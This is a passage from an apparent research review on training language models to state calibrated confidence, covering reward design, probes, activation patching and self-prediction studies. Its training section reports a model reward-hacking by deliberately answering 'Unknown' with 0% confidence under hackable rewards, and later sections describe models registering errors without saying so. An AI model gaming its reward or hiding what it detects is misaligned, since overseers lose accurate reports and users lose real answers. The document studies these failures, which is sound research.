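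1. f′(c)/(c − 1) and g′(c)/c are equal at every confidence. This makes the gain and the loss from a slight increase in confidence balance when the stated confidence is honest.
2. That shared value is never positive, so higher confidence never reduces the reward for a right answer or increases the reward for a wrong one.
3. At the lowest confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

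For RLCR, f′(c) is 2(1 − c) and g′(c) is −2c, so both ratios equal −2. At 80% confidence, raising confidence slightly increases the reward at a rate of 0.4 if the answer is right and reduces it at a rate of 1.6 if the answer is wrong. These effects cancel on average when the answer has an 80% chance of being right. The third condition also holds, since right and wrong answers both receive a reward of 0 at 0% confidence.

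The Brier penalty alone fails the third condition, because at 0% confidence a right answer scores −1 and a wrong one scores 0. Log loss also fails it, no matter how large the reward for correctness is, because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as confidence approaches zero. The ordinary right-or-wrong reward satisfies all three conditions, but only with ties. It gives a model no reason to answer wrongly, but also none to state its confidence honestly.

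### What happened in training

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 (3B) with 13 different rewards on four datasets. BigMath and DeepMath-103K contain mathematics problems. Each HotpotQA question comes with a set of passages, two of which are relevant. In a modified version, easy questions keep both relevant passages, medium questions lose one, and hard questions lose both, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training. The table shows the model's accuracy in percent under five of the rewards. For each reward, it also shows the chance of being right below which a deliberately wrong answer has a higher expected reward than an honest one.

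| Reward | Hacking pays below | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Medium | Hard | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | never | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 32.3 | 53.1 |
| RLCR | never | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 31.2 | 51.1 |
| Correctness, doubled Brier penalty | 50% | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 31.9 | 0.0 |
| Correctness, log loss | 65% | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 27.5 | 0.0 |
| Brier penalty only | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

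With the Brier penalty or log loss alone, accuracy was at most 0.03% on every dataset. With the doubled Brier penalty, the model gave up more often on the hard questions in the modified HotpotQA set. It got about a sixth fewer easy questions right than with the correctness-only reward, and less than half as many hard ones.

Some of the model's answers from the last step of training show how it did this. It answered one question the same way in all eight attempts, with 60% or 70% confidence. On another, it wrote "Unknown" or something similar all eight times, always with 0% confidence. On a third, it gave up six times and answered "Hog" twice, once with 60% confidence and once with 70%.

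To give up selectively, the model must distinguish questions it is likely to get wrong from the others and act on that distinction. This looks more like control than anything RLCR rewards. But in this dataset, the model could have just noticed that the relevant passages were missing, as any reader could.

A model won't necessarily use the loophole. On the original HotpotQA, Qwen 2.5 (3B) stayed about 65% accurate under both the doubled penalty and log loss. Gemma 4 (E2B), another small model, didn't lose accuracy under log loss even on the modified version. Damani and colleagues also trained a larger model on modified HotpotQA with log loss. It showed no sign of hacking and scored 59.5% on HotpotQA, against 62.1% with RLCR. They suggest that the outcome depends on the data and the size of the model.

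Reducing the log loss penalty to about a fifth of its size also prevented hacking. The loophole then existed only at confidences below the lowest the model could state. Accuracy stayed close to what it was with the correctness-only reward.

RLCR has no such loophole, but it gives models little incentive to attempt hard questions. Qwen 3 (4B) declined to answer 25% of the hard questions in modified HotpotQA after RLCR training, compared with 6% after correctness-only training and 27% before either kind of training. Its accuracy on them was 18.9% with RLCR and 21.3% with the correctness-only reward. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.10 on average under the correctness-only reward but 0.01 under RLCR. The model may therefore have had too little to gain from guessing, though Tan and colleagues do not establish the cause.

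### Leaning towards over- or underconfidence

Non-hackable rewards can still differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence relative to underconfidence. Under RLCR, a model with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.04 in expected reward if it states either 40% or 80% instead of 60%. Tan and colleagues also tested a reward that gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. Under this reward, the same model loses about 0.04 by stating 40% and about 0.08 by stating 80%, so a model that is unsure of its chances does better to err on the low side. Other rewards in the study penalize underconfidence more.

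The results on BigMath mostly followed these leanings. Qwen 2.5 (3B) was overconfident by 32 percentage points with the correctness-only reward, by 18 points with the reward that leaned furthest towards overconfidence, and by 2 points with RLCR. One reward that punished overconfidence more made the model underconfident by 4 points, but the reward that leaned furthest towards underconfidence left it about half a point overconfident.

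A good deal of hedging doesn't show up in these averages. Tan and colleagues divided the BigMath problems into thirds by how often a different model, Llama 3.1 (8B), had solved them. With RLCR, Qwen 2.5 (3B) stated an average confidence of 86% on the easy third and got 95% right. On the medium third it stated 72% and got 75% right. Its overall average implies that it stated about 50% on the hard third, where it got only 31% right. Its confidence fell as the problems got harder, but by much less than its accuracy.

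RLCR also improved discrimination. The model's AUROC across all the BigMath problems was 0.82, compared with 0.53 under the correctness-only reward. Accuracy was 67% in both cases, so better answers can't explain the difference. Part of the 0.82 reflects differences in difficulty that Llama's record would also reveal, since the AUROC was only 0.68 within the easy third and 0.72 within the medium third. Both are still well above the 0.52 that the correctness-only reward produced within each third, so RLCR taught the model more than uniform hedging or a coarse sense of difficulty. The remaining discrimination could come from the model's own state or from finer features of the problems.

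Punishing overconfidence more heavily can also slow learning. On the easy DeepMath problems, accuracy was 33% with the reward that most favoured underconfidence, even though that reward is non-hackable, and 53% with the correctness-only reward. Tan and colleagues saw slower progress with rewards that favour underconfidence. They suggest that a model that starts out overconfident gets more reward for its less confident attempts, which are also less often right, so training has fewer right answers to reinforce.

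In a few runs, the stated confidence stopped improving. During one RLCR run on modified HotpotQA, Qwen 2.5 (3B) settled at an average confidence of about 10% and stayed there for hundreds of steps while its accuracy rose. Its written analysis often expressed high confidence in the same answers. Tan and colleagues think the model mistook the 0-to-100 scale for a 0-to-10 scale, and that training reinforced the mistake because a low number was safer early on. When they repeated the affected runs from the same starting model, the problem mostly didn't return.

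## Where a stated confidence comes from before training

A confidence reward can connect a model's report to an internal signal only if the model has such a signal. Models' stated confidence before this training doesn't suggest that they have one. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) asked ten open models, before they answered each multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. The correlation between these estimates and accuracy was only 0.04. The models may have had no information about which questions they would get wrong, or they may have had it but not used it in their estimates.

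### Looking inside a model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, and updates that list through dozens of layers. A mechanism called attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones.

A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. Researchers choose the weights so that the sum predicts something, such as whether the model's answer is right, and then test the probe on new examples. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another to see whether the output changes. Activation steering adds a direction to the model's activations, and for confidence this direction is usually the average difference between high-confidence and low-confidence activations. A probe shows that information is present, and patching and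 steering can show whether that information affects what the model writes.

### From the answer to the number

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced how Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, produces its stated confidence. They showed it a trivia question and the answer it had given earlier. The prompt continued with a line break, instructions for rating confidence, and a colon, after which the model wrote its rating.

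The model might work out its confidence only at the colon, by looking back at the question and answer. Or it might evaluate the answer at the line break and retrieve that evaluation later. Information can't flow backwards, so the activation at the line break can't depend on the request for a rating. The experiments support early evaluation, in three steps:

1. Information moves from the answer to the line break. When Kumaran and colleagues blocked the line break's attention to the answer, about 20% of ratings changed. Blocking had the most effect at layers 22 to 28.
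2. The line break stores an evaluation. Steering there raised or lowered the rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25, while steering at the next token did nothing. In another test, they replaced the answer's activations with averages from other questions, and confidence fell to the lowest rating. Restoring the original activation at the line break, in a single layer, brought some of the confidence back.
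3. The evaluation moves from the line break to the colon. Steering at the colon worked best at layers 30 to 35, later than at the line break. Blocking the colon's attention to the line break changed about 21% of ratings. Blocking its attention to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than blocking its attention to an irrelevant token.

The line break might have stored the content of the answer instead of an evaluation of it. To check, Kumaran and colleagues took the line break's activation from a question answered with low confidence and put it into one answered with high confidence. The confidence rating fell, although the text of the question and answer stayed the same. The reverse swap raised the rating, and swaps between questions with similar confidence caused no such shift.

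These effects are partial, and Kumaran and colleagues consider this the main route but not the only one. The blocking results come from a short prompt. With a longer one, blocking the colon's attention to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information could pass through the hundred or so tokens in between. The line break played the same role in Qwen 2.5 7B, and in Gemma on mathematics and general-knowledge tests. It also played this role in Magistral Small, a reasoning model, but disrupting the line break alone had little effect there, apparently because the written reasoning contained the same information.

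The model's stated confidence reflects more than the probabilities it gave to the tokens of its answer. Six measures of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the activation at the line break explained 38%. Interventions at the token just before the answer, where the model chooses the answer's first token, also left stated confidence unchanged. But stated confidence was worse than the average token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

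Kumaran's follow-up with four models, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), found that stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would later commit to its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. So the stored evaluation may be closer to a readiness to commit than to an estimate of correctness.

The activation at the line break depends only on the text before it, so the model assesses its own answer just as it would if a person had typed the same answer. Kumaran and colleagues relied on this when they pasted earlier answers into the prompt. The mechanism fits Nelson and Narens's definition of monitoring, since information about an answer reaches a process that assesses it, but it doesn't require any record of how the model arrived at the answer.

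Something else seems to raise the stated confidence just before the model gives it. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) took questions that two models with three billion parameters had answered wrongly but confidently, and replaced the wrong answer with the right one. In some cases the model's preference for high ratings over low ones fell sharply, so it favoured its own wrong answer over the right one. They traced this preference to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and late layers, that act at the last token before the rating. Removing 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference on two sets of factual questions. Many of the same components appeared on all three sets they studied, which suggests a general tendency to give high ratings.

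Steering these components improved calibration. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. This error fell from 0.49 to 0.11 in Qwen 2.5 (3B) on questions about obscure facts. Lowering all the ratings together could improve calibration about as much without improving discrimination.

### What the number leaves out

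If a model's activations contain information that its stated confidence doesn't reflect, a probe of those activations should predict the model's errors better than the stated number does. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested this using questions about future events, accompanied by news articles. They tested Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which was trained for forecasting, and two GLM models that had no special training for the study.

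| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated confidence | Calibration error, probe | Calibration error, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

For Eternis-Forecaster, the probe was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence but no better at discrimination. When the model stated 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 75%, it was right 44% of the time. Anyone with a record of its past forecasts and their outcomes could correct those numbers without looking inside the model. The probe had a similar advantage, because the researchers had fitted it to the outcomes of earlier forecasts.

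The GLM models' stated confidence seems to lose information about which answers are wrong. Some of the probe's lead could have come from reasoning that already revealed the answer or a probability. After Sarfati and colleagues removed those cases, the probe's lead in AUROC was 0.11 for GLM-4.5-Air, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.15. For GLM-4.7-Flash it was about 0.06, and the interval included zero.

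Much of this signal comes from the prompt. Probes on Eternis-Forecaster reached an AUROC of about 0.76 before the model began to reason. When a larger version had to answer immediately, its confidence closely tracked its confidence after reasoning (rank correlation 0.90), and on 67% of questions it gave the answer it most often gave after reasoning. The smaller forecaster was right at least 86% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer, and at most 33% of the time when they didn't. A probe could therefore do well by detecting whether the articles pointed to a likely answer, which a careful reader could also judge.

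*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that probes were better calibrated than stated confidence in all three domains it tested. Probes on activations from after the solution had lower calibration error than those on activations from before it. This fits the evidence from Gemma that a model evaluates an answer once it is complete.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation for the lost information. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on mathematics, general knowledge, trivia and questions that invite common misconceptions. They measured each model's accuracy on a question by having it answer 50 times. In Qwen, a probe's readings correlated with this accuracy at 0.80, even though the prompt never mentioned confidence. A second probe predicted stated confidence. The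 two probes' weights pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.04.

Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents its chance of being right separately from the confidence it states, but the right angle between the two probes' directions doesn't prove this on its own. Probes at right angles can still give identical readings. This would happen if one probe used only the first number in an activation, the other used only the second, and the two numbers were always equal.

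Miao and Ungar calculated the average difference between a model's high-confidence and low-confidence activations, and between its high-accuracy and low-accuracy ones, then compared the directions of the two differences. When the model only had to rate its confidence, the similarity between these directions reached +0.26. When it had to solve the problem and rate its confidence in the same output, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, so activations associated with higher confidence tended to be associated with lower accuracy. RLCR also asks for an answer and a rating in one output, so its training may start from this negative relationship. But Miao and Ungar measured activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written an answer, so their result doesn't cover the later evaluation that Kumaran and colleagues found.

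Steering along the confidence direction changed the stated number. Mistral's average stated confidence on mathematics problems ranged from 23% to 99%, depending on the strength of the steering. Miao and Ungar then built a system that steers the stated number to match a probe's estimate of accuracy, which reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven. The information the probe read from the model was therefore good enough to improve the model's stated confidence, although an outside program had to apply it.

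### Detecting an error without predicting failure

A probe can also detect something that resembles doubt but is only weakly related to whether the answer is wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models arithmetic problems with two to four steps and secretly replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong one, for example by adding one to the correct value or multiplying it by ten. The dataset had 1,400 worked solutions to 500 problems. The models were from the Qwen and Llama families and had three to eight billion parameters, and one also ran in a reasoning mode.

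Probes detected the altered solutions with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model. They also detected types of error missing from their training examples, with an AUROC above 0.91. Yet none of the models running without the reasoning mode hedged in any of its 258 solutions. When Goel and colleagues required a confidence score, the scores took only two values, and answers were wrong about equally often at both.

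The models seem to detect the mistake without mentioning it, but the same probes couldn't predict whether the altered step would make the final answer wrong (their AUROC was 0.47 to 0.53, about chance). Even a model that reported the probe's reading perfectly would not have told its user which of the altered problems it would fail. Without the reasoning mode, the models solved only 23% to 31% of the unaltered problems, so hedging was justified whether or not a step had been altered.

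Goel and colleagues also had the models redo the altered step. The probe had detected an error in 96% to 100% of the altered solutions, and after the redo it detected one in only 32% to 39%, but accuracy barely improved. They claim only that the models' activations contain information about the error, not that the models use it.

In the work on Gemma, probes could decode both correctness and stated confidence at the token after the line break, even though steering there had no effect. *Not One Belief* (2026) points out that a probe may also learn the task itself instead of revealing what the activation represents. For instance, a probe for correctness could succeed by identifying the topic of each question.

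### One signal for several tasks

If a model uses a signal of uncertainty, the signal should affect more than one kind of output. *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* tests this. The researchers found directions in the model's activations that tracked its uncertainty about which option to choose in factual multiple-choice questions. They then tested the same directions on other datasets and tasks, including stating a confidence and deciding whether to delegate a question.

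The directions transferred across datasets and tasks, and steering along them changed how the model delegated. This is better evidence that the model uses the directions than a probe could provide, because the researchers changed the signal itself. Removing the directions had weaker and less consistent effects, so the model can apparently also rely on other information. Steering may also push a model harder than its own uncertainty normally does.

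These results suggest that training could strengthen existing connections instead of creating a new signal. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* tests that idea in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Does a model predict itself better than another model can?

A signal can guide a model's behaviour without containing information that only that model has, since it may only reflect how obscure each question is. To test for such privileged access, researchers have a target model and a second model predict the target's behaviour from the same text. In the stricter version, both models first train on the same record of the target's past behaviour. If the target still predicts itself better, it probably has information that the other model lacks.

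*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that results so far are mixed. Binder and colleagues found in 2024 that a model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations did so better than a second model trained on the first one's behaviour. But Song and colleagues found in 2025 that models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own word probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

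Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, compared models on a set of tasks called Introspect-Bench, without training them for the tasks. In some tasks, a model had to predict a particular word of its next response, or the choice it would make in an ethical dilemma after reasoning. In others, it had to identify which of five similar questions had produced one of its responses, or guess a secret word from clues it had written. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

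In these tasks, a model predicts its own words and choices, not its chance of being right. It can predict the fifth word of its response by starting to compute that response, whereas another model would tend to compute a different one. This gives the model an advantage in predicting itself, but doesn't require it to assess how well it is doing.

Later tests mostly found that models have no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, used reinforcement learning to make three models better at questions about themselves, such as how likely an edit to the prompt was to change their answer. The models improved, but Qwen predicted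 Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. An own-model advantage did appear when they compared Qwen3-8B with GPT-OSS-20B, so the result depends on the pair. A model's general ability seems to matter at least as much as whether it is predicting itself.

The most relevant test for confidence is whether a model can predict its own success. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict which general-knowledge questions each of them would get right. When the input included the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging Llama's answers, probably because it had more knowledge. When the input included only the questions, the two were about equally good at predicting either model's success.

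In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) suspected that agreement between models was hiding a private signal, meaning information about a model's success that only its own activations carry. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own activations or another model's on the question alone. The models were Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave little or no advantage over another model's. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a probe on Llama's activations could predict Qwen's success quite well by predicting Llama's.

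Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now gave better predictions for every model and dataset. The advantage was small, between 0.015 and 0.034 AUROC when a larger Qwen model was also available as an outside predictor. It was absent in the early layers and grew in later ones, as expected if it reflected whether that model could retrieve the fact. There was no advantage on mathematics questions.

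This selection of questions puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, because any cue to the other model's success is now misleading. The advantage therefore overstates how much a model's own activations would help on ordinary questions. The test also used probes, so it doesn't show that the private information affects the confidence a model states. Still, it suggests that training on factual questions can connect stated confidence to a small private signal, while training on mathematics may have to rely on signs of difficulty that other models can detect equally well.

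## What confidence training changes inside the model

Confidence training might connect a model's report to information about its errors already present in its activations. Or it might teach the model something else, such as which kinds of question it tends to get wrong. Yax and colleagues examined what trained confidence tracks. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examined which parts of a model's output and activations change when a reward is used to train its stated confidence.

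### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Yax and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test, along with a large set of medical questions and arithmetic problems such as 48,213 × 87. The models chose an option without written reasoning, so the researchers could calculate two quantities from the probabilities of the options. Accuracy on a question is the probability of the right option. Output consistency is 1 − H / log M, where H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. It is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability.

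They then trained each of the ten models to predict its own accuracy before answering. They added small trainable matrices to the model's layers and a linear probe at the end, which turned the last activation into a number between 0 and 1. Training reduced the squared gap between that number and the original model's accuracy on the question. They kept whole topics out of the training data for testing. For example, they trained models on subjects including biology, law and physics, then tested them on history, philosophy and computer science.

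On the held-out topics, the average correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73. The untrained models wrote a percentage, while the trained ones gave their prediction through the probe, so some of the rise may come from the probe rather than the training.

### Why consistent errors get high confidence

Even with a correlation of 0.73, confidence can be systematically wrong. Yax and colleagues plotted confidence against accuracy for one model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the held-out medical topics, and the points formed a U. Confidence was close to 1 when accuracy was, and lower when accuracy was middling. But on many questions where accuracy was close to zero, confidence rose again when it should have been at its lowest.

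Three imaginary questions with four options each show how this can happen.

| Probabilities of the options | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Right option 95%, the others 1.7% each | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| All four options 25% | 0.25 | 0 |
| One wrong option 95%, the others 1.7% each | 0.02 | 0.82 |

On the last question, the model picks the same wrong option 95% of the time. Its accuracy is about 2%, but its answers are just as consistent as on the first question. If its confidence depends only on consistency, it must give both questions the same confidence. Suppose the model's most common answer is right on 80% of the questions where it is this consistent. The confidence that minimizes squared error is then the average accuracy on those questions, which is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.017, or about 0.76. This estimate is reasonable for the group but far too high for the last question.

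This would also explain why Qwen's trained confidence never fell below 25%, although its accuracy on many questions did. A model with no preference among four options is guessing, so its accuracy is 25%, and a reasonably competent model does better than that when it has a strong preference. To predict less than 25%, the model would need some sign that its preferred answer was wrong.

Qwen's confidence rose almost linearly with consistency. The correlation was 0.94, compared with 0.81 between confidence and accuracy. Across all ten models, confidence on the academic and medical questions correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy, by 0.12 on average.

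Consistency is a useful guide only if the answers a model gives most often are usually right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested this on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. GPT-4.1 had an average consistency of 0.89, higher than that of a smaller model, but its consistency was a worse guide to which answers to keep. Training after the initial text-prediction stage can concentrate a model's probability on one answer, right or wrong. Using such a model's own consistency to train it may then teach it less.

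### Confidence on familiar questions

The pattern reversed on arithmetic. Yax and colleagues held out multiplications by a one-digit number and trained the models on the other problem types. Qwen's confidence on the held-out problems correlated with accuracy at 0.99 but with consistency at only 0.84, so Qwen gave low confidence to problems on which it consistently chose a wrong answer.

The held-out multiplications closely resemble the training problems, which include adding one-digit numbers and multiplying by two-digit numbers. Philosophy resembles law or physics much less. To see whether this similarity mattered, Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on every dataset. Models trained on academic or medical questions stated confidence that followed consistency on every dataset, including arithmetic, and models trained on arithmetic did the same on academic and medical questions.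 Models therefore seem to need training on similar problems to detect arithmetic errors, which are not easier to detect in general.

They also measured how far each of 38,581 test questions was from the 100 most similar training questions, using a separate model that represents texts as points in space. As this distance increased, confidence was further from accuracy and closer to consistency (correlation 0.49).

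Early in training on academic and medical questions, the models' confidence followed consistency on both the training questions and the held-out topics. With more training, confidence came to match accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but it still followed consistency on the held-out topics. The later improvement therefore came mostly from knowledge about particular questions. On arithmetic, this early phase was very brief, and confidence soon followed accuracy on the held-out problems too.

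Output consistency is easy to compute from the last layer, which produces the probabilities of the options, so a probe placed there might pick it up. Yax and colleagues therefore retrained all the models with the probe halfway through the network. Confidence was less accurate, with a correlation of 0.55, but on academic and medical questions it still tracked consistency more closely than accuracy, and by as much as before. On arithmetic, confidence had tracked accuracy more closely than consistency, but the gap fell from 0.27 to 0.02. Information about consistency is apparently available by the middle of the network, while using a record of past results seems to require later layers.

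### Self-knowledge or a track record

Yax and colleagues call consistency tracking a first-person form of metacognition, because the model reports how concentrated its own beliefs are. They call accuracy tracking third-person, because an outside observer could learn the same thing by watching which questions the model gets wrong. Accuracy tracking resembles what model B did with history and chemistry, but with much finer categories. The more accurate reports in this experiment are therefore the weaker evidence of self-monitoring. A developer who tested a model only on questions like those in its training would see very accurate confidence reports and could easily mistake a memorized track record for self-knowledge.

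The first-person label needs a further test, because questions that one model answers inconsistently often get inconsistent answers from other models too. Yax and colleagues compared each model's confidence with its own consistency, but another model's consistency might have predicted that confidence nearly as well. The private signal that Ashuach and colleagues found was small at best, which is also a reason for caution. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, five models predicted, without any training, which answers each of five target models would get right, and models had no systematic advantage in predicting themselves. When a model's confidence tracks its consistency, the model may be drawing on its own state or on a sense of how hard the question is for models in general.

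The experiment also differs from training with a confidence reward. Yax and colleagues trained the models on known accuracies and read confidence from a probe instead of having the models write a number. The models gave their confidence before answering, so they couldn't use the evaluation that Gemma stores after an answer. They were also fairly small and compressed to save memory. Most importantly, the training left them unable to answer questions, so each model was predicting the accuracy it had before training, and nobody could test whether its confidence affected what it did.

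### What a confidence reward changed

Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a Llama model with eight billion parameters that kept answering. The model reasoned about a factual question, answered it and then wrote its confidence in the answer. They used the same reward as RLCR.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 34.5% | 35.8% |
| Average stated confidence | 86.9% | 40.3% |
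| Expected calibration error | 0.383 | 0.049 |
| Brier score | 0.504 | 0.166 |
| Share of errors with confidence above 70% | 88.6% | 3.9% |

The last row comes from tests on five sets of questions. After training, the calibration error was larger on those tests, at 0.119, but it had fallen from 0.408.

Lowering every stated confidence would produce much of this improvement. The model's average confidence in its right answers fell from about 93% to between 39% and 70%, depending on the dataset. A model that always stated 35.8% confidence would make no strongly overconfident errors. But if its accuracy were also 35.8%, its Brier score would be 0.23, clearly worse than the trained model's 0.166.

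The trained model also gave right answers higher confidence than wrong ones within each dataset, so it had learned more than which datasets were hard. The gap was between 16 and 36 percentage points, compared with about 9 points overall before training. Rescaling the untrained model's confidence was not enough to match the trained model's calibration. On one dataset, a single correction fitted to the untrained model's past results left a calibration error of 0.185, compared with 0.036 for the trained model.

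Guo and colleagues also had the model attempt each question repeatedly. The correlation between its stated confidence and the share of correct attempts rose from 0.18 to 0.52. They don't report how confidence compared with the consistency of the model's answers, which would show whether the reward had taught it to track that consistency or its success rate on similar questions. Answers that are mostly correct are also consistent, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

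### A sharper readout or a change in output

To find where training had changed the model, Guo and colleagues ran the original and trained models on the same text and compared the probabilities they gave to each next token. The difference per token was by far the largest at the confidence digit. The probabilities hardly differed at the word "Confidence" before it or at a typical reasoning token. But the text contains so many more reasoning tokens that their small differences added up to most of the total.

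They also compared activations at the confidence digit using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when two models place the same examples close together and the same examples far apart. It stayed close to 1 in every layer. When they instead trained the model to write a marker for doubt during its reasoning, its weights changed by a similar amount but its late layers diverged. The high CKA after confidence training was therefore not simply a result of training too weak to alter the activations.

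Guo and colleagues conclude that the reward sharpened a confidence signal that already existed. Decoding the activations layer by layer partly supports this. The original model gave high confidence digits to both right and wrong answers. After training, the late layers shifted many wrong answers towards low digits. The conclusion also fits evidence that models without confidence training evaluate an answer before they rate it, and that probes can detect errors better than the stated number does. If so, the reward mainly improved how the model converts its evaluation into a digit.

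The reward could instead have changed only the output. The model might have learned to write a low digit after multi-step questions or answers containing obscure names, without using its own uncertainty. This would also change the digit most and leave a typical reasoning token almost unchanged. CKA would stay near 1, because the activations already represent the topic and form of the question. The two explanations differ in what information the digit now depends on, which neither the token comparison nor CKA measures.

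A high CKA between the model before and after training doesn't rule out a new confidence signal. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) found that CKA fails to detect changes outside the ten directions in which activations vary most. Confidence can be encoded in a single direction, so training could add a signal along a direction with little variance and leave CKA close to 1.

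Another experiment bears more directly on where the confidence originates. Guo and colleagues found that replacing the activation at the confidence digit had almost no effect, while replacing activations at random reasoning tokens had a larger effect. They infer that the model builds up its confidence as it reasons and only expresses it at the digit, but they call the result suggestive because each intervention changed the state of only one token. The reasoning also contains the topic of the question as well as any sign of difficulty, so disturbing it may disrupt much more than the confidence.

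Kumaran and colleagues swapped activations between questions in Gemma. Doing the same before and after confidence training could help show what training changed. The two questions should share a topic and form, but the model should answer only one of them reliably. If training sharpened the readout, moving the stored evaluation from one question to the other should change the stated confidence more in the trained model than in the original. If the trained model relies on topic and form, the swap should have little effect on it.

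The effect of training also depends on which existing signal it sharpens. In untrained models, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with the probabilities of the answer options. The remainder predicted correctness barely better than chance, though it still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer. A reward for accurate confidence should therefore do little to amplify the remainder. It should instead favour the part that overlaps with the answer probabilities, or information that the untrained model's stated confidence left out.

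### When the numbers move but the ranking doesn't

Some confidence training changes what a model says about its answers without helping anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, reports a clear case of this failure and a plausible cause. Cacioli preregistered the method and success criteria, then had Gemma 3 4B answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. The number of right answers to a question set its target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. Cacioli then trained the model on its own most common answer to each question, followed by the target confidence. Cacioli calls the number of right answers self-consistency, but it measures accuracy, since a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times scores zero.

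To avoid teaching the model wrong answers, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right. Almost all of these had a confidence target near 95%, so the model could do well in training by writing 95% every time. On 1,000 new questions, its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The study stopped there under the rules Cacioli had set.

In an exploratory follow-up, Cacioli put the other 893 questions back. The AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained with the same targets in shuffled order stayed at chance, so learning the format alone doesn't explain the gain. The model wrote 95% for about half of the new questions and got 77% of them right. It wrote 5% for nearly all the rest and got 22% right. These numbers are poorly calibrated but separate right answers from wrong ones well. Before any training, a probe had reached 0.805,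 so the stated confidence came close to what could already be read from the model's last layer. The trained model may not have used the same information, since it could have learned surface features of questions it always gets right or always gets wrong.

Accuracy was again lower after this version, at 49.7%. It fell just as far when the model trained only on right answers, so training on wrong answers probably didn't cause the drop. The drop means the training changed the answers as well as the confidence, so part of the higher AUROC may come from answers that are easier to judge.

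A wider gap between average confidence in right and wrong answers can also be misleading. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) measured confidence as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, not as a stated number. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B to be more confident in its right answers to science questions doubled the gap, from 0.076 to 0.152. But meta-d′, a standard measure of how well confidence discriminates between right and wrong answers, did not improve. Doubling every confidence score would have the same effect, because it would widen the gap without changing the order of the answers. However, the result is only weak evidence that discrimination stayed the same, because the estimate was uncertain enough to allow a sizeable gain or loss.

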